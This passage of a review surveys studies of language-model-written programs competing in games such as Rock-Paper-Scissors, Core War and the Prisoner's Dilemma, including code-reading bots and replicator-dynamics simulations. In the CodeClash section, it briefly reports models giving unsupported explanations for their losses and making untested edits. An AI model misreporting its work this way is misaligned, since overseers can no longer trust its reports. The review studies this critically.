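Those outside opponents were 43 hand-written bots from international Rock-Paper-Scissors programming competitions. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so a program can look for patterns in its opponent's play. The weakest bots play rock every time, while the competition winners run many predictors at once and follow whichever has worked best. A program that plays at random breaks even on average against all of them.

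Hennes and colleagues use two measures. Let u(π, b) be the average score of a program π against bot b, where the score is throws won minus throws lost, and let n be the number of bots.

Population return = (1/n) × the sum of u(π, b) over all the bots

Population exploitability = −(the lowest u(π, b) for any bot)

For example, a program that scores +300, 0 and −30 against three bots has a return of 90 and an exploitability of 30. Its aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability, which is 60.

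All variants used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran for 20 iterations. In the zero-shot variants, the model wrote each program once. In linear refinement, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, keeps many versions of a program and has the model modify the ones that score well. The table gives results for the final mixtures.

| Variant | What the model saw of its rivals | Population return | Population exploitability | Aggregate score |
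|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Descriptions | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Linear refinement | Code of the top five | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Linear refinement | Descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Zero-shot | Descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Zero-shot | Code of all | 166.6 | 220.9 | −54.3 |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |

Zero-shot programs had about the same average score whether or not the model had information about its rivals, but their worst results were very different. Without that information, at least one bot beat them by more than 600 throws out of 1,000.

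A program that earns more against weak rivals is likely to be easier to exploit. To profit from a bot that always plays rock, a program has to play paper more than a third of the time, and a cleverer rival can detect this and play scissors. The results for AlphaEvolve and the zero-shot variant with descriptions fit this pattern. AlphaEvolve was less exploitable but earned less than half as much. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the equilibrium giving weak programs little weight, which leaves the search little to gain from learning to beat them.

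A program can earn a much higher return without being much more exploitable, though. Linear refinement with code earned three times AlphaEvolve's return, and its exploitability was only 12.5 higher, well within the variation between runs. Adapting during the match also helps. The program with the highest return, 238.3, ran 32 predictors in parallel and gave most weight to those that had recently been right, so it could exploit a simple bot without committing to any pattern in advance.

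Results from Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker with six cards, were similar. A strategy very close to equilibrium won 62.1 points from a bot that always calls. AlphaEvolve's programs won 110.3 from the same bot and lost only 4.4 to the near-equilibrium strategy. The best program estimated how often its opponent folded and adjusted its own bluffing accordingly.

Population exploitability covers only the opponents in the test, and a stronger opponent could exploit a program more. This limitation matters especially in an open-source game, where the rival can read the current code. A rival could run a deterministic Rock-Paper-Scissors program to find that program's next move and then win every throw, which none of the 43 bots could do.

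Hennes and colleagues also found signs that a model writes narrower code when it sees fewer rivals. Some variants showed the model the five most heavily weighted programs, and others showed only those above a minimum weight. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on one recent program, so the second rule can show the model only one rival. For linear refinement with code, using the second rule instead of the first cut the return from 159.8 to 57.3 and raised exploitability from 37.7 to 183.2. Showing the top five gave a better aggregate score in three of the four comparisons and a slightly worse one for linear refinement with descriptions, but scores varied a great deal between runs. If the effect is real, it applies to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents, which always had one rival to study.

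### Does seeing the rivals' code help?

In the CodeClash test described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that access to the rival's code raised the win rate only of the model that opened it least. (Their main text places this test in Core War, but an appendix places it in Halite, another programming game.)

In their wider analysis, GPT-5 judged how the models went about their rewrites, and the results suggest why access made so little difference. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that the model's own analysis and tests did not justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave unsupported explanations for its losses in 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a game of survival on a grid. Theories of repeated best response assume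 that each rewrite is the best reply to the rival's last program, but many of these rewrites were closer to guesses.

Yang and colleagues also argue that models adapt badly after a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those after a loss, and o3's win rate fell from 65% to 26%. Part of this drop would appear even if the models adapted well. A model loses more often to strong opponents, and in a tournament it plays the next round against the same opponent, so rounds after a loss are harder than average. A fairer comparison would use only rounds against the same opponent.

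The models did poorly against programs written by skilled people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the eight models overall, won no rounds against one expert's bot. In a separate test, models tried to climb ladders of human-written programs, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, with seven rounds to beat each program before facing the next. No model completed either ladder. Most runs ended when the model failed to win the seventh round, often after winning most of the earlier ones. Since the models could rewrite their code for each new opponent, the ladders measure how well they adapt rather than how well a finished program performs against an unfamiliar opponent. All these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably get further.

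In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) normally gave every agent all the other agents' programs, the rankings and the match logs after each round, and each agent then rewrote its own program. To isolate the effect of the code, they also ran a second round in which agents had only feedback on their own programs. The table shows scores in Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row.

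| Model | First program | Rewritten without rivals' code | Rewritten with rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
| Doubao | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 |
| Gemini | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 |
| GPT | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| Qwen | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 |

Three models did better with their rivals' code than without it, and three did worse. Only Claude used the code to improve on its first program, and only Gemini improved without it. Scores as low as 0.02 suggest that some rewrites broke a working program. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine what they learn from others' code with what they learn from their own results. But their main experiments followed a single sequence of rewrites, so repeating them might give different results for some models.

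Access to code also led agents to copy each other. In Texas Hold'em, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own logic in the second round and imitated another agent. In Hold'em and Bridge, the gap between strong and weak agents narrowed over the rounds, with correlations of about −0.8 between the round number and the spread of scores. In Gomoku the spread hardly changed, and in Chess it grew while average performance fell. Each correlation is based on four rounds, so these results are suggestive at most. Agents that copy this readily might also copy CliqueBot, giving it the identical partner it needs.

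CATArena cannot show whether the programs would beat unfamiliar opponents. Fu and colleagues score each program against every version that the participating agents wrote in any round, so the score combines results against opponents the agent had studied with results against later ones it had not. Their test on "unseen variants" changes the rules of the game, for instance by reversing the ranking of poker hands, but keeps the same group of opponents.

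### Opponents the programs had never met

Core War provides the clearest measurement of how narrow a program becomes when it is written to beat one opponent. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. In each of 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini modified an existing program, and the search kept the versions that fought best. The model saw only the program it was modifying, not the target's code, so the tuning came entirely from selection.

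For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. A single evolved program, however, beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. The collection does well because it contains a specialist for nearly every opponent, but a player who had to submit one program without knowing the opponent could not pick the right specialist. The search still did more than memorise its targets, since a program that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one attempt, without any search, beat only 1.7% of the human programs.

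*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared how programs performed against known and unknown opponents in a simulated capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. A language model rewrote strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines over 400 steps, using results against each training opponent as feedback. The finished programs played five opponents from training and five that the search had never used. Two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, kept the training opponents fixed, while Li and colleagues' own system, FAMOU, added each new champion to them. The win rates below are averages over three runs. In some rows, the rates against known opponents were calculated from the reported overall and unknown-opponent rates.

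| System | Model | Known opponents | Unknown opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 points |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 points |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 points |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 points |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 points |
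| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 points |

With DeepSeek's model, ShinkaEvolve's programs did best against known opponents but won barely a third of their games against unknown ones, so choosing a system by its training results would have meant choosing the wrong one. The size of the gap between results against known and unknown opponents can also be misleading. With Gemini's model, the two older systems had the smallest gaps because their programs were weak against both.

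Besides the old champions, FAMOU had two other features that could also explain its advantage. It doubled the weight of whichever opponent the current champion did worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, that opponent's share rises from 20% to 40% and each of the others falls to 15%. FAMOU also tested promising programs in 20 games per opponent instead of three. Li and colleagues had found almost no relation between three-game scores and scores from 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11), so a search that relied on three games would often promote lucky programs.

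They then removed each feature in turn and scored performance over all ten opponents, combining wins and margins. The score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the old champions, to 0.424 without the extra weight and to 0.385 without the longer tests. It was 0.432 with all three removed. Each figure comes from one run and combines known and unknown opponents. The figures suggest that some apparent tuning to particular opponents is tuning to noise. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment may have the same problem, because an agent that sees one result from a program that moves at random may rewrite its own program in response to luck.

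A FAMOU program also competed at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, and finished first in the round-robin on real boats and third in simulation. Its opponents were other teams' entries, which is about as close as this literature comes to testing a program against opponents its developers did not choose.

### What keeping old rivals changes

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of competing against old rivals over several rounds. They ran 96 lineages, each starting from a different human-written program. In every round, they searched for a program that could beat the previous champions and added the winner to the list. They measured each champion against 317 human-written programs that they had not used in the search.

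The share of opponents that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds, even in runs where each new program faced only the latest champion. A changing opponent may not be enough by itself to produce this improvement, because all the runs also used earlier champions as starting material for the next search. The code could therefore preserve old skills even when new programs no longer faced old opponents. Adding more past champions as opponents had a clearer effect on cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing up to ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

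The lineages also grew more alike in how they performed against the human programs, while their source code stayed as varied as before. Independent searches can thus produce programs that behave similarly but that CliqueBot would reject because their code differs. A champion's code does contain some information about its generality. A simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of the code explained about 46% of the variation in how many human programs a champion could beat or tie.

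*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps old programs as both opponents and examples. The game is a wrestling match in which each player tries to push the other out of a ring. A new program enters the permanent pool only if it wins more than 60% of its matches against the pool's members. The language model receives the code of the three highest-rated members before it writes, and a second step analyses lost matches and proposes repairs. After 20 improvements, the programs in the pool all played each other, and newer ones had higher ratings than older ones.

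This is some evidence against simple cycling, because a program that beat only its immediate predecessor would not keep rising in such a ranking. It is little evidence of generality, because the only outside opponents were a random player and three programs from simpler prompting methods, all of which the evolved program beat every time. Lv and colleagues did not run a version without the pool, so its contribution is unknown. The pool may also have supplied less varied opponents than its description suggests. The selection formula makes the chance of choosing an opponent proportional to e raised to the power of its rating, and ratings start at around 1,200. Taken literally, a program rated 10 points above another would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen first, and the lower-rated members would hardly ever play.

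*Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* comes closest to addressing cooperation. Its programs evolved against a changing Hall of Fame, which produced both robust cooperators and elaborate deceivers, as the previous section described. A varied set of rivals evidently does not favour either one by itself, possibly because the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on which opponents are in the pool.

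In the 10-round game with the usual payoffs, DefectBot earns 50 points against CooperateBot and 14 against tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 30 against either. If a share x of the pool are CooperateBots and the rest play tit for tat, DefectBot does better on average when 50x + 14(1 − x) > 30, or when more than four ninths of the pool are CooperateBots. A Hall of Fame that preserves naive programs can therefore keep exploitation worthwhile long after authors have stopped writing them.

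An author facing this pool can do better than either DefectBot or tit for tat by treating the two kinds of rival differently. One way is to probe: defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and defect from then on only if the rival did not retaliate. Another is to read the rival's code at run time and recognise what it is. Leaving last-round defection aside, the payoffs are:

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against tit for tat | Average if a quarter are CooperateBots |
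|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| DefectBot | 50 | 14 | 23 |
| Probing program | 48 | 29 | 33.75 |
| Program that reads code correctly | 50 | 30 | 35 |

Probing gives a program most of the benefit of reading its opponent's code, because one defection against tit for tat lowers its score by only one point. The loss is much larger against a rival that responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round. After the first defection, the probing program can earn at most 14 points in total from such a rival, compared with 30 from steady cooperation. Accurate run-time reading is therefore most useful in a mixed pool that includes some of these rivals, or in a single play, where a program has no chance to probe.

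## Selection of programs by payoff

Programs can also spread without anyone rewriting them. If authors copy the programs that have earned the most, those programs become common and the others die out, whether or not anyone understands why the successful ones worked. Researchers have simulated this process for hand-specified programs that read each other's code, for model-written programs that see only past moves, and for the instructions given to a model for writing programs. The outcomes range from full cooperation in every run to almost complete defection.

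### Replicator dynamics

The standard model of such selection is replicator dynamics. Suppose a very large population contains several types of program, which meet in random pairs. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, x the list of all the shares, and A the payoff table, in which the entry Aᵢⱼ is what type i earns against type j. Type i then earns (Ax)ᵢ on average, which is the sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over all types j. The population as a whole averages xᵀAx, the sum of xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ over all types i. The replicator equation gives the rate at which each share changes:

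dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

A type's share grows if the type earns more than the population average, and it grows in proportion to its current size. A share of zero therefore stays at zero, so the equation cannot introduce a program that nobody is using. Two types with equal payoffs keep the same ratio to each other.

In a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a CliqueBot earns 3 against another CliqueBot and 1 against a DefectBot. In a population of 10% CliqueBots and 90% DefectBots, it averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A DefectBot earns 1 against every opponent. The population average is 1.02, so the CliqueBots' share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1.2 − 1.02) = 0.018.

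When CliqueBots make up a share p of the population, that share grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p). This is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so CliqueBots eventually take over from any starting share above zero. But because the rate depends on p², they spread very slowly when rare. Suppose one unit of time is how long a type earning one point above average takes to multiply by about 2.7. CliqueBots then need about 5 units to grow from 10% to half the population, 51 from 1%, and 502 from 0.1%.

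Programs that recognise each other from their code can spread from any starting share of the population, but tit for tat needs a minimum share because it cannot recognise a defector before the first move. In a 10-round match, it earns 9 points against DefectBot, where another DefectBot would earn 10. If tit for tat has a share p and the rest are DefectBots, it averages 9 + 21p and they average 10 + 4p. It grows only if p is above 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out below that. In a 1,000-round match, the threshold drops to about 0.05% because one lost round hardly matters.

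CliqueBot's brittleness is also a problem under selection by payoff. Suppose two versions differ by one comment and so defect on each other. If version A has 60% of the population and version B has 40%, A averages 2.2 and B averages 1.8, so A takes over, although B is just as good a program. Adding defectors doesn't change the result. If A starts with 10%, B with 5% and DefectBot with the rest, both versions grow at first. But by the time A reaches 60%, B has only about 4% and earns 1.08 against a population average of 1.72, so B shrinks. Selection by payoff can thus produce a common text without any agreement between authors, but that text is the version that was more common at the start.

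Programs that cooperate with a wide range of rivals can let unconditional cooperators spread, and defectors can then invade. In a population of DupocBots, CooperateBots earn as much as anyone else, so their share stays constant under the replicator equation. In a finite population, however, it can drift upward by chance. If CooperateBots have a share c and DupocBots have the rest, a newly arrived DefectBot earns 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c. If c is above one half, this is more than the 3 that the other programs earn.

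Cooperation can survive the invasion. DefectBots earn more than DupocBots only while CooperateBots outnumber DupocBots, and CooperateBots lose more to the DefectBots than DupocBots do. From a mixture of 60% CooperateBots, 39% DupocBots and 1% DefectBots, the DefectBots rise to about 11% and then die out, leaving about 37% CooperateBots and 63% DupocBots. From 95% CooperateBots, 4% DupocBots and 1% DefectBots, the DefectBots reach about 97% before the DupocBots recover. The DupocBots' share falls to 2.4% on the way, which would be a single player in a population of a few dozen. Chance could easily remove that player, and the DefectBots would then take over.

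### Selection among instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to their three types of Kimi-K2 agent: payoff-maximising (PM), cooperative (CPM) and deceptive (DPM). They filled in the payoff table with the average payoff of each type against each other type, and started with a third of the population in each. (Their equation as printed lacks a pair of brackets, so that xᵢ no longer multiplies the population average, but their explanation describes the standard equation.)

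In the Coin Game, PM agents took over from every starting mixture of the three types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-CPM and all-DPM populations were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which one the population approached. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that CPM agents succeed in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are cooperative and simple to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and time.

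A pure population is stable only if its members do at least as well against each other as a newcomer does against them. CPM agents must therefore earn at least as much from each other as PM and DPM agents earn from exploiting them, which is plausible if the CPM agents retaliate, as tit for tat does. Since all types generally earned the most against CPM agents, a pure CPM population probably earns more than a pure DPM population, the other stable one. Selection by payoff can still leave a population in the DPM state, because a few CPM agents among many DPM agents do not earn enough to spread.

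The competing types are instructions, and each instruction produces many different programs. A takeover by DPM agents therefore does not mean that deceptive code has taken over. Selection also cannot pick out the best program written under an instruction. If one CPM agent wrote an excellent program and nine wrote poor ones, the table would contain only their average payoff.

The simulation also keeps the table fixed while the shares change, so no agent writes a new program in response to what has become common. In a real population of adapting authors, an agent surrounded by CPM agents would see their code and write something different from what it wrote against a DPM agent.

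For this reason, the simulation does not test whether the surviving programs are in equilibrium. A program equilibrium has to withstand every alternative program, but the simulation tries only two other instructions, so it can miss a program that would displace the survivors. For example, in a population of tit for tat programs playing 10-round matches, tit for tat earns 30 and DefectBot earns 14, so the population looks secure when DefectBot is the only alternative. But a program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth can invade. If it has a share q of the population, it averages 32 − 4q and tit for tat averages 30 − 3q. It is ahead at every share, so it takes over, and everyone's payoff falls from 30 to 28.

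The stability results also depend on small differences between averages from a limited number of runs. The appendix lists the Prisoner's Dilemma matches behind the table as "50-shot", which may mean they lasted 50 rounds instead of the 10 used in the main experiment. Longer matches would favour CPM agents, because a last-round defection would then add 2 points to a score of 150 instead of 30.

### When aggressive programs spread

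Selection has been tested in more varied ways on programs that cannot read their rivals' code. Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, using three "attitudes" (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three styles of prompt. The Default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The Refine prompt added a round of self-criticism and rewriting. The Prose prompt first asked for a strategy in a realistic setting, such as a trade negotiation, and then had the model convert it to the game. Each combination of model, attitude and prompt produced 25 strategies, and ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into Python. The researchers fixed a bug if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise had the model write a new strategy.

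They then simulated selection with a Moran process, which models small populations and includes chance. Each of the 12 players has an attitude and, for every match, draws one of that attitude's 25 programs at random. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation chooses one player to copy, with a probability proportional to that player's total payoff. The copy replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share of the population, so that share is the baseline for the results.

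The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 100 runs. The balanced populations started with four players of each attitude, and the mostly aggressive populations started with eight aggressive players and two players of each of the other attitudes. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model and prompt | Balanced start | Balanced start, with errors | Mostly aggressive start | Mostly aggressive start, with errors |
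|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If payoffs made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

With 100 runs, differences of a few points mean little. Aggression never did clearly better than its starting share, and without errors it usually did much worse.

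The main exception was ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt and a mostly aggressive start, where aggression won about as often as chance alone would predict. Two aggressive programs earned an average of 1.81 points each per round, but a cooperative program earned only 1.55 against an aggressive one, so aggression was the best reply to aggression. Two cooperative programs earned 3.00 each. In a population with eight aggressive players, the two strategies do almost equally well: summed over its 11 matches, an aggressive player earns 21.37 points per round and a cooperative player 21.38. With fewer cooperative and neutral players, aggression would have the advantage. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), a shorter version of the study, warns that aggression could sustain itself in this way.

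Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs exploited others too poorly to pose the same threat. With the Default prompt, they earned 1.42 against cooperative programs, which earned 1.41, indicating that both sides mostly defected. A small group of cooperative programs could do better by playing each other. In a very large population containing only Claude's cooperative and aggressive programs, cooperation would spread from any starting share above about 9%, compared with 22% for ChatGPT-4o's.

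Willis and colleagues consider the Refine prompt potentially dangerous because it made aggressive programs more successful without making the others much better. The results support this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose aggressive programs took over balanced populations 16% of the time with refinement and 4% without it, but not for ChatGPT-4o. When most of the starting population was aggressive, ChatGPT-4o's refined aggressive programs took over less often than the originals did (49% against 66%). Self-criticism had made them more cooperative, which raised their own payoffs but raised the cooperative programs' payoffs against them even more, from 1.55 to 2.53. Aggressive programs then earned less than cooperative ones against every attitude, and they took over only because of their large initial share and chance.

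Random errors usually helped the aggressive programs. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide exploitation, because a defection may be an accident and the case for retaliating is less clear. A simpler explanation for some of the results is that errors disrupt cooperation, so cooperative programs gain less by meeting each other. Claude's cooperative programs with the Default prompt earned 2.99 each without errors and 2.07 with them. With the Refine prompt and errors, Claude's aggressive and cooperative programs earned nearly the same against every attitude, so selection barely favored either, and aggression won about as often as its starting share would predict. If the programs could have read each other's code, they might have been able to tell an accidental defection from a programmed one.

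### Larger groups

The follow-up study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It used three newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three group games, each model wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies in prose and then turned them into code, making 9,216 strategies in total. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, so that the results would not depend on one word.

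All three games last 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects:

- In the Public Goods Game, a cooperator gives up 1 point. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among everyone.
- In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group cooperates. A defector keeps an extra point either way.
- In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone defects in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

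Each program receives only the number of other programs that cooperated in the previous round, not their code or individual moves, so it cannot punish a defector without also punishing the cooperators in the group.

The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users play in groups of 4 or 64, and each then compares results with one randomly chosen peer. The user copies the peer's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 50% if the peer did equally well and 52.5% if the peer did better by 0.1. Users draw a new program from the set for the copied model and attitude instead of copying the peer's program. Occasional random changes keep every combination available. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and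 group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

The table shows the final share of Collective users and the group's welfare, where 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
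| Common Pool Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated every game. GPT-5.4 Mini with the Selfish attitude was the most common combination in both the Public Goods Game (65% of users) and the Collective Risk Dilemma (80%). Universal defection would score about 24% in the Collective Risk Dilemma, so the observed score of 23% does not indicate partial success. The worst possible result in that game is to fall one cooperator short of the threshold, because nearly half the group has then contributed without any benefit.

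Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective users, and its success can make up for the losses of Collective users in mixed groups. But group size also changes what a player gains by defecting. In the Public Goods Game, a contributor gets back 0.5 of each point contributed in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so withholding a point gains a player 0.5 points in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one. One player's cooperation is also more visible in a small group, where it can keep conditional cooperators cooperating.

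One of the robustness checks supports these other explanations. When users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, a Collective user was less likely to meet only other Collective users by luck. If such luck had sustained cooperation, the Collective share should have fallen, but it stayed at 40% in the Public Goods Game and went from 56% to 54% in the Common Pool Resource game. The strength of selection mattered more, as making users more responsive to payoff differences generally reduced the Collective share. Large groups did badly at every strength tested.

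The labels again only partly predict how the programs behave. In the Common Pool Resource game with groups of 4, 41% of users ended up with Gemini's Selfish programs, yet welfare was 91%. Gemini's programs managed the resource well in small groups whatever their label. In groups of 64, its Collective programs reached only about half the possible welfare, even when every player used one.

The study by Willis and colleagues also offers some evidence on whether model-written programs defect at the end of a match, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's published results leave open. They ran every program against all possible histories of a seven-round, four-player game. The Selfish programs of all three models almost always defected in the last round. Most Collective programs did not, except Gemini's in two of the games. The models can evidently write last-round defection into a program, and they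 do so when the prompt asks for selfishness.

### A population of programs that read code

The best case for cooperation comes from programs that people specified by hand. Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs into a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program sees its opponent's exact code. They used machine-checked proofs to establish the result of every pairing except two, which depend on an open question about proof length. One program exploits another if it defects while the other cooperates.

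| Program | Rule | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | DefectBot, DBot, EBot |
| DefectBot | Always defects | None |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the rival would do to CooperateBot | OBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the rival would do to DefectBot | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the rival would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | None |
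| EBot | Defects if the rival would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the rival would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof that the rival will cooperate | None |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the rival will defect | DupocBot |

TitForTatBot simulates OBot against CooperateBot and cooperates because OBot does. OBot defects because it finds that TitForTatBot would defect on DefectBot. TitForTatBot is vulnerable because it bases its move on how its opponent acts toward another program, whereas DupocBot checks how the opponent will act toward DupocBot.

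The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Duclaux and colleagues computed every equilibrium of this game, including those in which players choose programs at random. They found 21 "extreme" equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others by mixing. These fall into three separate components:

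| Component | Extreme equilibria | Programs that players use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0% | 0 |

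In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Otherwise, a player could gain by switching to DefectBot or OBot. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t that of TitForTatBot, with DupocBot making up the rest. DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it averages 3c. This must not exceed 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so c is at most 2/3. OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must not exceed 2 either. When c is 2/3, t is at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. If c is smaller, the minimum probability of DupocBot is higher.

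The minimum depends on the payoffs. With the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator is relatively more tempting, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 1/4. DupocBot's importance does not depend on the payoffs in this way. Without it, OBot or DefectBot would destabilize any always-cooperating mixture of the remaining seven programs.

Duclaux and colleagues then ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 starting populations, drawn at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 runs. Only DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived in 30 runs, only DupocBot in 8, and only DupocBot and CooperateBot in 7. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

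The starting populations were fairly favourable to cooperation, since each program had an average share of one eighth. DupocBot would have started below 1% of the population in only about 7% of them. The simulations therefore show that cooperation wins when a good conditional cooperator is already present in reasonable numbers. They are weaker evidence of what happens when somebody introduces the first DupocBot into a population of defectors.

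In two of the robustness checks, not every population reached full cooperation. In one, Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 points against it and DupocBot earns none. Of the 1,000 populations, 97.5% reached full cooperation and 23 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. The other check changed an assumption about DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot, whose outcomes depend on the open question. The main results assume that DupocBot finds no proof and exploits both programs, earning 3 points from each. The check assumes that it finds a proof and cooperates, earning 2 from each. Under that assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 remained at full defection.

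Duclaux and colleagues explain that DupocBot invades such populations very slowly because it gains nothing until it meets another copy of itself. Its growth follows the same formula as that of CliqueBots among defectors. The longest simulations lasted a billion units of time, so in the runs still at full defection, DupocBot's share must have fallen to around one in two billion or less. In the model, these populations may still be moving toward cooperation, but in any actual population DupocBot would have died out.

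Adding two more proof-based programs to the library with the trolls restored full cooperation in every run. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its rival's. It behaves nearly the same as DupocBot, and identically against the original eight programs. The troll looks for DupocBot's exact code, so it does not recognise CIMCIC.

### Why the populations differ

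The four sets of simulations differ in almost every respect, so the results cannot be put down to any single cause.

| Study | What spreads | What a program sees | Form of selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | Individual programs | The rival's exact code | Replicator dynamics | Full cooperation in nearly every run |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Instructions | The rival's code and past moves | Replicator dynamics | PM wins the Coin Game; CPM and DPM are both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
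| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Attitudes | Past moves | Moran process with 12 players | Aggression usually at a disadvantage, but often wins if it starts as the majority |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Combinations of model and attitude | The number of cooperators in each past round | Imitation among 512 users, with random changes | Selfish users dominate large groups |

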